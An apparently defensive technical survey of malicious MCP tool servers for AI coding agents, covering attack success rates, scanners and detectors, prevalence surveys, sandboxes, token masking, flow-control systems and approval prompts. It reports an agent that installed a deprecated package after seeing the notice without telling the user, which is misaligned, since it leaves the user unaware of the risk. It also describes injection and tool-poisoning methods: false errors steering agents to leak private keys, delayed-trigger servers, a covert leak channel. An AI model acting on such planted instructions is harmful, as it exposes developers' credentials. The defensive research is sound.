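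The success rate over many attempts can't be calculated from the rate for one attempt alone. If attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol were independent, a 3.1% chance of success on each would give about a 38% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The measured figure was 20.0%, presumably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. The 20 successes in the example are therefore an average over many users, and one developer's risk could be far higher or lower depending on the task.

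An average over many attacks also depends on which attacks the researchers chose. Birhan and colleagues report a success rate of 64.4% across all their attacks, Maloyan reports 53.7% on a set of 847 MCP scenarios before adding defences, and *INFUSE* (2026) reports 19.6% across 19 models. These differences are weak evidence of whether agents are becoming safer, because the tests contain different attacks as well as different models. Huang and colleagues chose the techniques most likely to succeed on each path, and state that their servers do not represent the malicious servers in circulation, only a handful of which had been made public.

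These experiments mostly leave out the user. In Huang and colleagues' runs, nobody read an approval prompt and refused a call. A developer who checks each call might notice a file path that has nothing to do with booking a flight, but one who approves everything would have no more protection than the test did. Neither rate measures how many developers check their calls.

The measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. Birhan and colleagues scored six attacks on four models in two ways. Fixed checks of what the agent had done gave an average success rate of 76.7%, while a language model that judged whether the attack had met its goal gave 83.3%. On their main results, a second model's verdicts matched the first's in 84.2% of the runs. A gap of a few percentage points between two tested models may therefore come from the scoring.

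A failed attack can still disrupt an agent's work. In *INFUSE*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the more resistant models, with an attack success rate of 8.4%, but the share of ordinary work it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when the material contained hostile text. An attacker who only wanted to break the developer's build would count many of those runs as successes.

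## How malicious servers are found, and how many there are

Someone who wants to know whether a server is malicious can read its tool descriptions, read its source code, run it in isolation, or watch it while people use it. These checks examine different parts of the server, so a malicious server may pass one and fail another.

### What each check can see

Reading the tool descriptions is the easiest check. A scanner connects to the server, requests its list of tools, and searches the descriptions for hidden instructions and the parameters for any that collect unrelated data. This works for both remote and local servers, but it doesn't check a tool's code or replies. The version server, for example, could pass with an innocuous one-sentence description about finding the latest version of a library.

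Reading a server's source code can reveal a function that opens private key files, or hostile text written into a tool's replies. But the operator of a remote server can keep the code private, or publish one program and run another. A local server's code may not reveal an attack either, because the hostile part may be in a web service it contacts, as in Kosman's weather demonstration.

A tester can run a server on an isolated, disposable machine, call its tools, and record which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. This can expose harmful code that the author disguised well enough to fool someone reading the code. But it only shows what the server did during the test, and a server can delay its attack until real use.

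A host, or a monitoring program between the host and the server, can also record each call and reply during real use. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes this as an advantage of tool servers over agent skills. Defenders can compare a server's calls and replies with known actions, whereas a skill's instructions take effect inside the model's reasoning. The monitor still has to detect a harmful reply before the model reads it. To stop the false "4.5", it would need the correct version number for comparison. It also can't detect which files a local server's process opens.

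### Why a clean result does not last

A short inspection may reveal little about a malicious server. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server named "productivity-suite", which security researchers found in August 2026. Its distributors promoted it through public pull requests to other people's GitHub projects. The server offered text formatting and summarization, but after three tool calls it changed its instructions to direct the agent to look for login keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history. A scanner that listed the tools once would have received the harmless version. Making more calls would have exposed the change, but another attacker could set the threshold at 300 calls.

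A review also goes out of date if the host fetches the latest version of a local server at every launch. Help Net Security notes that skills are less exposed to such updates because they are usually static files that someone has to update by hand.

The operator of a remote server can change its answers without publishing an update. The version server's operator could return correct answers to everyone on Monday and "4.5" to one company on Tuesday. The server's descriptions, its published code and a test run on Monday would all look clean. A review of a local server stays valid longer if the user pins the exact versions of the package and its dependencies, but the answers may still change if the code fetches them from elsewhere.

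### Two scanners and 120 generated servers

Zhao and colleagues tested two popular open-source scanners on malicious servers they had made with a generator, which combined ready-made parts, such as launch commands, start-up code and tools, into complete packages. They used it to make ten servers for each of the twelve attack categories, adding harmless parts to vary them. Ten tools and ten resources alone can form more than a million combinations, so a list of known malicious packages would be easy to evade.

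The first scanner, mcp-scan from Invariant Labs, flagged 4 of the 120 servers, all of which had poisoned tool descriptions. It mainly examines descriptions and the flow of information between tools, and most of the attacks were in parts of the server that it didn't analyse. It also has to launch the server to get the descriptions, so any malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes. A developer who scans a suspicious server on an ordinary laptop may have their tokens stolen.

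Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard uses a language model, GPT-4o in this test, to inspect a server's configuration and source code. Out of ten servers for each type of attack, it caught all ten with malicious start-up code, seven with malicious tool code, four with poisoned tool descriptions and two with harmful tool output. A misleading sentence in a tool's reply may look like normal text, unlike a command that opens a connection for an attacker, which looks suspicious wherever it appears. Each scan cost about $0.50 and took around ten minutes, and Zhao and colleagues found the results unstable.

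In the earlier test, a detection counted only if the scanner identified the actual attack, and warnings about unrelated problems were ignored. This is stricter than counting any alert, which partly explains why the same scanners scored much higher in a later test.

### How Connor works

Huang and colleagues built a detector called Connor that works out what each tool is for and then looks for behaviour that does not fit that purpose. It targets local servers and works in five steps:

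1. Connor examines the command that starts the server. It splits the command into parts, marks risky elements using 425 known patterns, and has GPT-5 judge whether the command does more than install and start the server.
2. GPT-5 reads each tool's description and parameter list and separates the tool's purpose from any planted instructions. Without this separation, a description that told the agent to read a private key could make the theft look like part of the tool's job.
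3. GPT-5 uses the purpose to write several ordinary requests that should lead an agent to call the tool.
4. An agent carries out the requests in a simulated host with 13 built-in tools, including ones that read files and run commands. The agent uses Claude Sonnet 4.0, which was the model most vulnerable to the researchers' attacks and is therefore more likely to set off a hidden one.
5. After each step, Connor finds the code that ran and summarizes the parts that handle inputs, return values and sensitive operations. GPT-5 compares this behaviour with the tool's purpose and with the earlier steps, then allows it, issues a warning or blocks the server.

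If the version server's code opened a private key file, Connor would probably block it, because the server's purpose, returning the latest version of a library, doesn't require a private key. The record of earlier steps helps when an attack has several parts. Sending a file to a website may be harmless, but not if the previous step read a password from that file.

Most of Connor's success comes from examining the code. Without the code summaries, the share of malicious servers it caught fell from 91.1% to 28.4%. Much of the harmful code never affected the tool's inputs or outputs, so a detector that checked only those would have missed it.

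### Connor's results

Huang and colleagues tested Connor on 134 malicious servers, 114 of which they had built, and 130 harmless ones. They report precision, the share of flagged servers that were malicious, and recall, the share of malicious servers that were flagged. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. A detector that flags everything has low precision, and one that flags only the most obvious case has low recall, so neither gets a high F1 score.

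The detectors were also run on 1,672 servers from public listing sites. In the table below, the first three columns of figures come from the test set, and the last two come from the listing sites. Ant Group's MCPScan is a different program from mcp-scan.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Alerts among 1,672 servers | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connor | 98.4% | 91.1% | 94.6% | 9 | 2 |
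| AI-Infra-Guard | 81.8% | 91.0% | 86.2% | 165 | 2 |
| MCPScan | 75.0% | 69.4% | 72.1% | 577 | 2 |
| mcp-scan | 60.5% | 58.2% | 59.3% | 212 | 0 |

AI-Infra-Guard caught almost exactly as many malicious servers as Connor, but it raised far more false alarms. It had weak results in the test by Zhao and colleagues, but here it used GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o, and any high-risk alert on a malicious server counted as a detection. The figures for mcp-scan imply that it flagged 78 of the 134 malicious servers and about 51 of the 130 harmless ones, so an alert from it was weak evidence that a server was malicious.

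Even Connor was wrong about seven of the nine servers it flagged on the listing sites. Its precision was 98.4% on the test set, but about half the servers there were malicious, so even a detector with a moderate number of false alarms would mostly have flagged malicious ones. On the listing sites almost all the servers were presumably harmless, so false alarms outnumbered the two real finds even at a rate of less than half a percent. Someone would have to check every alert by hand, but nine alerts take much less work than 577.

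Some false alarms came from the simulated agent's behaviour. When a tool failed because a library was missing, the agent sometimes downloaded the library itself, which didn't match the tool's purpose. Other alerts concerned tools that run any code the user supplies, so no stated purpose can clearly limit what they should do.

Connor did worse on malicious servers that other researchers had built, missing 9 of 20. Huang and colleagues consider eight of the nine outside its scope, because those servers returned false information or sent out only dummy data. Without those eight, it caught 11 of 12. That scope is reasonable for a detector of system compromise, but it leaves false information largely undetected. Connor warned about tools that returned made-up stock prices or the same weather every time, but it did not block their servers. It might not even warn about the version server's "4.5"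 if the server's code fetched the number from a website.

Connor can also miss an attack if its own requests never trigger the harmful code, or if the attack needs a user to call several tools in a particular order. If a real host lets Connor trace the model's interactions, Connor can run there as a monitor to catch attacks like these and to check replies that the server gives only in real use.

### Honest servers that expose files

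A scan can also find servers that have dangerous flaws but aren't malicious, and the two kinds are easy to confuse. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for tools that could read files outside their proper scope if an outsider influenced their arguments. They found one in Anthropic's server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The server's tool for adding files to a project accepted the location of a private file elsewhere on the machine. Another tool, which shows changes to the project, could then return the file's contents to the agent.

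The MCP-FSD system estimates which files a tool needs and plants a fake credential outside that area. It then checks that an attack on the unprotected server returns the fake credential, that a normal request still works with the server in a sandbox, and that the same attack fails in the sandbox. Passing all three checks shows that the flaw is real and that restricting file access would stop the attack without breaking the tool.

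The researchers catalogued 21,097 servers but could analyse the tools of only 4,806. Of these, 787 (16.4%) could handle files even though their main category was something else. That isn't evidence of wrongdoing, since a note-taking server, for example, would normally save files. Further tests confirmed 150 vulnerable instances, each a combination of a tool and a file-access policy. Dividing 150 by the number of servers would therefore not give the share of servers with the flaw.

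Huang, Tang and colleagues assume that the server's author is honest. Their main test checks for the fake credential in the tool's reply, so a malicious process that read the user's tokens and sent them straight to its author could pass. Their count therefore measures how many openings honest developers leave for outsiders and can't be used to estimate how many developers are attackers.

### The OX Security survey

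OX Security's *Plug and Pray* survey, published in November 2026, is much larger. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October, including MCP servers, agent skills, and packages from PyPI and npm, the public index of JavaScript software.

Of the MCP servers that OX flagged, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code when someone installed or imported them. Among flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%. Hostile text was more common than install-time code in both groups, but it may not have been more common than harmful code overall, because a malicious server's code can also run at start-up or during a tool call.

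The survey also reports that 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure that the publisher controlled, where an outsider can't verify which code is running. OX could identify a source owner for 70% of them, compared with 93% of npm packages. Of the malicious cases in the sample, 82% were already malicious in the first version OX observed. This suggests that most authors in the sample didn't build trust with a clean version before adding an attack, although OX may have missed earlier versions.

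The main difficulty is that the percentages have unclear denominators. The 542,207 components cover all four groups, and Infosecurity Magazine does not give the number of MCP servers among them or the number of servers that OX flagged. It explicitly ties the 22% and 16% to flagged servers, but it is unclear whether the 67% and 70% describe flagged servers or all MCP servers. OX also sells a security platform, so it benefits if companies conclude that their existing checks are inadequate.

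### Why the counts do not give a prevalence rate

The 22% in the OX survey describes what flagged servers contained. It doesn't depend on how many servers OX flagged, so it can't show what share of all servers is malicious. A flagged server also isn't necessarily malicious, as the false alarms from other scanners show.

Huang and colleagues confirmed two malicious servers among 1,672, or about 0.12%, which is the closest thing to a prevalence rate. This figure is better read as a minimum for an unusual group of servers. The researchers began with 13,526 listed servers and kept only those written in Python or JavaScript that ran without extra configuration. This excluded servers that need a token to start, which may be the most attractive kind for a thief to publish. The researchers describe manual checks only for the servers that Connor flagged, so the rest may include malicious ones. The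 sample also could not include servers that listing sites had already removed.

Some widely quoted figures include servers that are risky but not necessarily malicious. The "one in four" in Help Net Security's headline comes from an analysis of popular servers and skills by the company Noma Security, and refers to servers that create a risk of code execution. Companies should consider that risk when deciding what to connect to an agent, but the ability to run code isn't evidence that a tool's author intends harm, since a legitimate coding tool may need it.

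To estimate how common malicious servers are, researchers would need a random sample that included remote servers, and a way to confirm or rule out an attack in each server sampled. They would also need installation figures, because the damage a malicious server can do depends on how many people install it. For remote servers, the estimate would apply only to the period when researchers were monitoring them.

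### How servers get installed

Listing sites could stop some malicious servers before anyone installs them, but many appear to do little checking. OX Security reports that 9 of 11 marketplaces accepted its malicious test server without review, and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. Song and colleagues submitted a test server to Smithery, MCP.so and Glama, and all three accepted it. Their result is weaker evidence of poor screening, because a careful reviewer might also have accepted a server that had no working malicious function and disclosed this in its documentation.

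Users don't reliably catch the malicious servers that listing sites miss. Song and colleagues built a simulated listing site with four malicious servers and eight harmless ones, then gave 20 people three tasks (blind selection, informed detection and attack vector analysis). The participants consistently struggled to identify the malicious servers. In interviews, the researchers found that participants were unfamiliar with the risks and tired of security alerts. Twenty people are too few to estimate precisely how often users miss malicious servers. A third of the servers on the simulated site were malicious, and people may be less watchful on a real site where they expect nearly everything to be safe.

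Sometimes the agent chooses which server to install. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes research by Glow Labs on what agents do when a developer asks for, say, "a GitHub MCP" without naming a package. In one documented session, the agent chose an abandoned server, apparently recalled from its training data, over the one GitHub maintains. Glow Labs found similar cases with several hosts and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

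The agent apparently supplied the old name from memory in 98% of the sessions Glow Labs examined, and the user asked for it in the other 2%. Glow Labs examined only sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned server, so the 98% doesn't measure how often agents make bad choices overall. People and automated systems have downloaded the abandoned packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, but that total doesn't include a count of the downloads an agent chose.

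These packages are not malicious. Glow Labs found four serious flaws in them but no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws. But letting an agent choose packages could weaken protection against malicious servers, because the developer may never look at the package's page. Company security tools may also miss a malicious server, because a server run through npx doesn't appear in a project's list of dependencies and its installation looks like a trusted process fetching a public package.

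Telling the agent to look up a package before installing it may not be enough. In one session, the agent checked the package on npm, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

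## How to confine the process and limit what output can cause

The operating system can limit the damage from a malicious server by restricting which files and network addresses the server's process can reach. The host can limit it further by restricting which actions the agent takes after reading the server's output, even if that output has misled the model. A user needs both restrictions, because a confined server can still return misleading output, and a host that checks every tool call still won't detect the server's code opening a key file.

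Rostamzadeh and colleagues matched known attacks to the part of the system that can stop each one earliest, and to a fallback if that part fails. They found that existing defences mostly cover the tools, leaving persistent gaps in the host, the network connection and the supply of server packages.

### Files and network addresses

The version server only has to read its own files and connect to the public package index. It doesn't need the developer's login keys or the configuration file with the other servers' tokens. A sandbox can grant only the access the server needs, and the operating system then blocks everything else.

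Sandboxes differ in what they let a process read. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can by default write only to the project and a few other folders, but it can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain credentials, so the user has to list the files to protect. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, by default allows reading from a shorter list of places and blocks the rest of the home folder. However, according to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, sandboxed commands can still read the settings of developer tools, including the tokens stored there for package registries, so that software installs work.

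The code editor VS Code can sandbox individual servers. According to its security page, the sandbox limits a server to the paths the user explicitly permits. But its *MCP configuration reference* has a setting for files a server may not read and none for files it may read, which suggests that a sandboxed server can read anything the user has not excluded. A list of forbidden files protects tokens poorly, because few developers know every place their programs store them.

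To limit network access, Claude Code runs a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, and gives sandboxed commands no other route to the internet. The proxy checks each requested address against a list of allowed ones. If a process under such limits read a token and tried to send it to an attacker's address, the connection would fail. The limits also break some legitimate software. Most database drivers, for example, ignore the proxy settings, so they can't connect even to an allowed address.

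Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox must limit both file and network access to work well. A process that can read a login key can send it out if its network access isn't limited, and a process without file limits can escape the sandbox, for instance by changing a start-up script that another program later runs without restrictions.

### Tokens the server cannot copy

The simplest way to protect a token is not to give it to the server. A host can start the version server with only the environment variables it needs. Copilot CLI has an option that removes named variables from servers' environments, and Claude Code has a setting that strips credentials from the programs it starts. On Linux, the sandbox also has to hide the user's other processes, or the server may read the withheld variables from them.

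An email server needs a token, but it doesn't have to hold the real one. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* describes a method called masking, which works for local servers inside Copilot CLI's sandbox. The server receives a placeholder instead of the token. When the server sends a request to an address the user has approved for that token, a proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token. A malicious server that sent its environment variables to its author would deliver only placeholders.

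Masking covers only the variables the user lists and the logins for Git and GitHub's command-line program. It doesn't hide tokens in files, and it fails with some programs, such as those that use the token to compute a signature for each request. The server can still use the real token at the approved address, so the token's permissions matter. For OAuth tokens, the Model Context Protocol's guidance recommends starting with low-risk permissions, such as reading, and asking for more only when a task requires it. Most servers use static keys instead, for which the user has to choose narrow permissions on the service's website, if the service offers them.

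Short-lived tokens, like frequently replaced keys, do little until the developer has removed the server.

### Pinned versions

A user can prevent silent updates by pinning a server, which means naming one exact version in the configuration. A developer who had pinned postmark-mcp at the version before 1.0.16 would not have received the line of code that copied every email. But pinning doesn't help if the chosen version is already malicious, and it has no effect on a remote server. It also delays security fixes from honest servers until someone reviews and approves the new version.

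Documentation often encourages users to have the host fetch the latest version of a server each time. The sample configuration in VS Code's reference does this for a browser-automation server.

### What MCP requires of hosts

*MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) covers hosts that offer "one-click" installation. Previously, a link or button could make such a host run a command that the user never saw. The proposal, numbered SEP-1024 and now final, requires the host to show the exact command in full, including all arguments, warn that running it may be dangerous, and wait for the user's explicit approval. VS Code and Cursor already had dialogs of this kind.

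A dialog like this would expose a command that downloads a program and then quietly sends a private key to a website. It would not expose the version server, whose command would name only a launcher and a package. The harmful code is inside the package, and the dialog doesn't show what the package does. Delimarsky acknowledges that users may approve a malicious command anyway and that an attacker may write one that looks legitimate. The requirement also applies only to new one-click installations, so it doesn't cover lines that a developer pastes into a configuration file or updates to a package already installed.

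MCP's guidance requires a consent dialog but only recommends a sandbox. A host *should* run local servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges, and *should* let the user grant more privileges when a server needs them. For the version server, the sandbox would help far more than the dialog. The guidance sets no rule on pinned versions or on how long tokens last.

### What hosts do by default

The table shows what four coding tools do by default with a newly installed local server, and what their sandboxes allow.

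| Host | Sandbox | Local tool servers | Outbound network in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off by default | Always outside it, with the user's full access | Only approved addresses |
| VS Code's server sandbox | Off by default; macOS and Linux only | Inside it, if the user turns it on for that server | Only listed addresses |
| Copilot CLI | Off until the user turns it on | Inside it by default | Open |
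| Codex | On by default | Not mentioned in OpenAI's description | Closed |

In Claude Code, VS Code and Copilot CLI, then, the version server would start with access to everything in the developer's account. Codex is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a limit on the commands that Codex runs, such as package managers and test programs, but that limit may not cover a tool server.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, though its name may lead users to think that it confines every program the agent uses. To confine the servers as well, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program. Anthropic points out that this also confines the agent's file tools. But it doesn't separate the servers from one another, so the version server could still read any tokens that the developer brought into the container for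 the other servers.

Sandboxes also differ in what happens when they can't start. Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox by default, while Copilot refuses to run them. Refusing is safer, since a developer may not notice that the protection is missing.

Some of these features are recent. VS Code's server sandbox was added in the March releases (GitHub, 2026), and GitHub announced a public preview of Copilot's local sandbox in June, at first for shell commands only (GitHub, 2026). The defaults may well become stricter, but for now a developer has to look up the settings for each host.

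### Why a label is weaker than a limit

Confining the server's process does not restrict what its replies can make the agent do. The obvious remedy is for the host to put markers around each tool result and state in the system prompt that anything between them is data, not instructions.

Markers and warnings can fail because the model reads them together with the result, and nothing forces it to follow them. Training makes it more likely to do so but can't guarantee it. In Tenet's tests, agents ran a planted command even though their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. A limit on actions still applies when the text misleads the model, because a separate program checks each call the model writes and refuses any that breaks a rule.

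VS Code restricts the agent's built-in file tools to the current project folder. If a false error persuaded the agent to fetch a login key from the home folder, those tools couldn't open it. However, in Kosman's demonstration the agent read the key through another server, which this restriction doesn't cover. The developer can also switch off tools that a task doesn't need, such as an email tool, so that the agent can't use them to send out secrets.

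But a fixed limit applies regardless of why the agent is acting. The agent should be able to send an email that the user requested, but not one prompted by instructions in a weather report. To distinguish these cases, the host has to track where the agent's information came from.

### Information-flow control

Information-flow control, a technique much older than language models, does this with labels that a program attaches to data and that the model cannot change. It has three steps when applied to an agent.

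1. **Label data by its source.** One label records whether the data is secret, and another whether it comes from a source the user trusts. A private key file is secret and trusted. The version server's reply is public and untrusted.
2. **Carry the labels forward.** If the model has read something secret, whatever it writes next counts as secret, because the secret may be in it. If it has read something untrusted, what it writes counts as untrusted.
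3. **Check each call against the labels.** The program refuses a call that would send secret data to a recipient not cleared for it. It also refuses a consequential action, such as a payment, if untrusted data influenced it.

The second step can be written as a formula. Let *s* be 1 for secret data and 0 for public data, and let *u* be 1 for untrusted data and 0 for trusted data. If the model writes a call after reading *n* items, the labels of the call are

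*s* = max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) and *u* = max(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ).

One secret item is therefore enough to make the call secret, and one untrusted item is enough to make it untrusted.

Kosman's calculator illustrates the rule. The false error has the labels *s* = 0 and *u* = 1, and the key file has *s* = 1 and *u* = 0. When the agent calls the calculator again with the key in the spare parameter, the call has *s* = 1 and *u* = 1. The program blocks the call because the calculator is not cleared for secrets, without having to detect that the error was false or that the text is a key.

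The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) stresses that harm can come from influence as well as content. In the flight-booking attack, the request for a hotel room would look normal. The problem is that the flight tool's output caused it, and only the label on the call shows that.

Such a cautious rule makes labels spread. After an hour's work, the conversation probably contains at least one secret and one untrusted result, so every further call is labeled both secret and untrusted. A strict program would then refuse nearly everything. Researchers have tried different ways to avoid this.

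### SAMOS

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes SAMOS, which puts the check in a gateway between the host and its servers. SAMOS labels whole tools instead of individual pieces of data. Someone gives each tool two labels, each high or low, for the confidentiality of what it reads and of the places it writes to. A session starts at the low level, each tool call updates that level, and the gateway compares every new call with the session's current level.

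Ntousakis applied SAMOS to an attack that other researchers had shown against GitHub's own MCP server, which is not malicious. In the attack, a user asks the agent to deal with the open issues in a public code repository. An attacker has written one of those issues, with instructions to collect information from all the project author's repositories and add it to the public project's front page. An unprotected agent reads a private repository and publishes what it finds. SAMOS marks the session as public when the agent reads the public issues. The gateway then blocks the agent's request to open the private repository, so the private information never reaches the model.

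The same rule would apparently also block a legitimate task that starts with a public bug report and needs a private file to fix the bug. The rule is also hard to apply in practice because the tool that reads files works on both public and private repositories, so no single label fits it. Its developer would have to make it report whether each repository is public or private, or split it into two tools.

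SAMOS is a better defence against planted text than against a hostile server. Ntousakis assumes that the tools themselves behave correctly and considers their developers the best people to write the labels. The version server's author could then label the tool as suitable for confidential data, and the gateway would let secrets through to it. To prevent this, the company using the server would have to label every tool itself, by hand. The gateway also monitors only the traffic that passes through it, so it wouldn't detect the server's process opening a file or a coding agent running a command with a built-in tool.

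Ntousakis also recommends a sandbox for malicious tools. A SAMOS label can also list what a tool needs, such as network addresses, folders and environment variables, and an administrator can turn that list into restrictions on the tool's container. A tool that adds two numbers would get no network or file access.

The only evidence is a case study showing that the gateway can block one known attack. It does not show how many attacks the gateway would stop or how many ordinary tasks it would interrupt.

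### Keeping the plan away from the data

Another approach keeps untrusted text from reaching the part of the agent that makes decisions. Willison proposed splitting the agent into two models, one that can call tools but never reads untrusted data and one that reads untrusted data but has no tools.

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, builds on this separation. It keeps the plan, which is the sequence of actions, apart from the data those actions handle, and it applies security rules in its own interpreter, the program that carries out the plan. In the running example, the plan might be to ask for the latest version, write the answer into the project's list and run the build. If the server's reply contained an extra command, CaMeL would treat that text as part of the version number, so it couldn't add a step to the plan.

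Making an agent commit to every step in advance is a much stronger protection than warning the model, but it suits some tasks better than others. A developer who asks an agent to find out why a build fails wants it to read the error and then decide what to do, which it can't do if it has already committed to every step.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the separation. In its system, ELBA, a model that reads untrusted data may still use tools, but flow rules restrict which calls it can make afterwards. ELBA labels each piece of data with the sources that influenced it, so a rule can treat a company's own documents differently from an unknown website. The paper compares ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted attacks. AgentDojo measures the share of ordinary tasks completed as well as the share of attacks resisted, because an agent that refused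 to do anything would resist every attack. Some of ELBA's failures on ordinary tasks occurred with no flow rules in force, mostly because the underlying model refused to do them, so the defence is not always the cause of a lower completion rate.

The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the runtime overhead of existing designs as substantial. Some designs track every variable through the agent's program. Others run the model more than once and compare the results, which multiplies the delay. Still others ask a language model to judge where information has flowed, so the protection again depends on a model's judgment. The survey also identifies how to decide when a program may safely relax a label as an unsolved problem. The agent can do little without such exceptions, but each one could let an attack through.

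Labels can also miss a leak. FIDES, a system that enforces both secrecy and trust labels, guarantees that secret data does not flow directly into a public call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that this guarantee does not cover cases where the secret only determines what the agent does next. Suppose hostile text tells the agent to look up one library if the first digit of a key is even and another if it is odd. Neither request contains any part of the key, but the server's author can tell from the request whether the digit is even or odd, and can repeat the attack for the next digit.

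### What a person can approve

When no rule fits, the host can ask the user. VS Code requires approval for calls to MCP tools by default, and the user can grant it for the current session, the project or all future work. Each wider grant means fewer interruptions but also covers calls the user has not seen.

The prompt appears before the call, so it can't cover the reply, and it doesn't show what the server's process does with the developer's files. For web pages, VS Code adds a second step that displays the fetched content before passing it to the model. A similar step for tool results would give the developer a chance to notice a planted command, but it would double the number of prompts. It would not help with "4.5", which looks like exactly what the developer wanted.

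The attacker may also influence what the approval prompt contains. Invariant Labs found in 2025 that Cursor's dialog did not show long arguments in full. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks before calling a tool that its server labels as destructive. This helps when the server is honest, but a hostile author can omit the label.

When a developer turns on VS Code's sandbox for a server, VS Code stops asking for approval and automatically allows all calls to that server's tools, on the grounds that the server runs in a controlled environment. The sandbox does confine the process, but it doesn't stop the server's output from steering the agent. If a false error gets the agent to put a secret into a call, no prompt appears, and the confined server may still be able to send the secret to one of its permitted addresses.

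Approval prompts also become less effective with repetition. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns that people who repeatedly approve commands pay less attention to them, especially in long sessions, and OpenAI presents its sandbox as a way to reduce this approval fatigue. Both cite the problem as a reason for their designs, but neither gives measurements. Trail of Bits adds that people tend to use AI assistants for work at the edge of their expertise, so they may be unable to judge a command even if they read it carefully.

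A sandbox reduces the number of approval prompts, but the remaining ones matter more. When Copilot's sandbox blocks a command, the agent may ask to run it again without restrictions. If the developer agrees, the command runs with the real tokens in its environment and without the proxy. In Claude Code, a developer's existing rule allowing a command also lets it run outside the sandbox without another prompt. A hostile server could exploit this by returning a false error that suggests a command the sandbox will block. The developer would see what looks like an ordinary failure and an offer to fix it.

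Some hosts can hand routine approvals to a second model. In Codex, this reviewer checks for signs of misuse such as data theft or attempts to find credentials, and Codex blocks the action if the review fails. The reviewer doesn't get tired, and it would have a good chance of noticing a private key in a request to a calculator. But VS Code warns that its reviewer can make mistakes and is not a security boundary. If a reviewer has only the version server's output to go on, it has no better reason than the first model to reject "4.5".

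Approval prompts are probably most useful if the host shows them rarely, just before an action that is hard to undo, and says where the information came from. "Install release 4.5?" gives the developer little basis for a decision. Almost anyone could choose correctly if the prompt were "Install release 4.5, which the version server reports as the latest? The package index lists 4.9", but the host has to compare the two sources before it asks.

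### The measures applied to the version server

In the table, the server's process tries to steal the developer's tokens. Its output contains either the false answer "4.5", an extra command, or a false error with a request for a private settings file.

| Measure | What it stops in the process | What it stops in the output | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| File restrictions | Reading tokens, keys and other projects | Nothing, if they cover only the server and the agent can still open the files | Someone has to work out which files the server needs |
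| Network allow-list | Sending tokens to the attacker's own address | Nothing directly, though a secret the agent hands over is harder to send on | Upkeep of the list; some programs can't use the proxy |
| Clean environment and masked tokens | Copying usable tokens from environment variables | Little, because a settings file may contain real tokens | Set-up for each token; some programs fail to log in |
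| Narrow, short-lived tokens | Nothing, but a stolen token does less and expires sooner | Some misuse of other services by a steered agent | More logins and permission requests |
| Pinned version | A hostile update | New hostile replies written into an update, but not replies fetched from elsewhere | Security fixes arrive later |
| Consent dialog at installation | A launch command that looks wrong, but not a hostile package | Nothing | One prompt per installation |
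| Flow rule for secrets | Nothing, because the theft involves no tool call | Sending the settings file to the server | Labels for every tool; some honest tasks fail |
| Flow rule for untrusted data | Nothing | The extra command, and also every installation based on the server's answer unless there is an exception | Exceptions for ordinary work; slower runs |
| Approval of each call | Nothing | A visible secret or a strange command, if the developer notices it | Time and attention |
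| Independent version check | Nothing | "4.5" | One more query, and a source the attacker doesn't control |

The first two measures give the most protection against theft by the process for the least effort, and they work best together. Among the measures for output, the flow rule for secrets has the clearest benefit, because a version server has no legitimate need for a private file. Many developers use hosts that don't offer such a rule, but they can get part of its effect by keeping secrets where the agent can't open them.

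The file restrictions, the clean environment and the pinned version don't protect against a remote server, because the program runs on its operator's machine. The only remaining protections are the measures that limit output and narrowly scoped tokens for any service the operator can log in to.

### What still gets through

A server that needs the internet can misuse an address it is allowed to contact, as postmark-mcp did. Suppose the version server is allowed to connect only to the package index. If that address also accepts uploads, the server's code could publish stolen data in a package for the server's author to download. Masking the token would not prevent misuse either, because the proxy would insert the real token into any request to the approved service.

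To close this gap, the proxy would have to check what each request does as well as where it goes, for example by allowing downloads and refusing uploads. Claude Code's proxy normally checks only the hostname and does not decrypt the traffic. The proxy could decrypt it, but then it could read everything the program sends, and software that accepts only certain security certificates would stop working. Checking what each request does would still not be enough for an email server, because a stolen copy of a message looks much like one the user wanted to send. The proxy would also need to compare the recipients with those in the agent's original call.

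Rules that protect secrets do not stop the false version number, "4.5", because it is public data going into a public list of libraries. A rule against acting on untrusted data would block it, but would also block the correct answer, "4.9", which comes from the same source. The developer installed the server in order to act on its answers, so they would soon add an exception, which would also let "4.5" through.

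An independent check gives the host a better reason to make an exception. Before installing a package, the host could look up the latest release in the package index and check the chosen release against a public database of known flaws. If the answers agree, the host can treat the version number as trusted and install the package. If they don't, it can stop and show the developer both. The check must be part of the host's code, because an agent that decides when to check may accept the server's claim that no check is needed.

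Some facts, such as the details of a flight booking, cannot be checked against a second source. In these cases, the host can limit the harm a mistake causes. It might cap the agent's spending, make changes on a copy before they reach the finished program, or hold a payment for a day so the user can cancel it.
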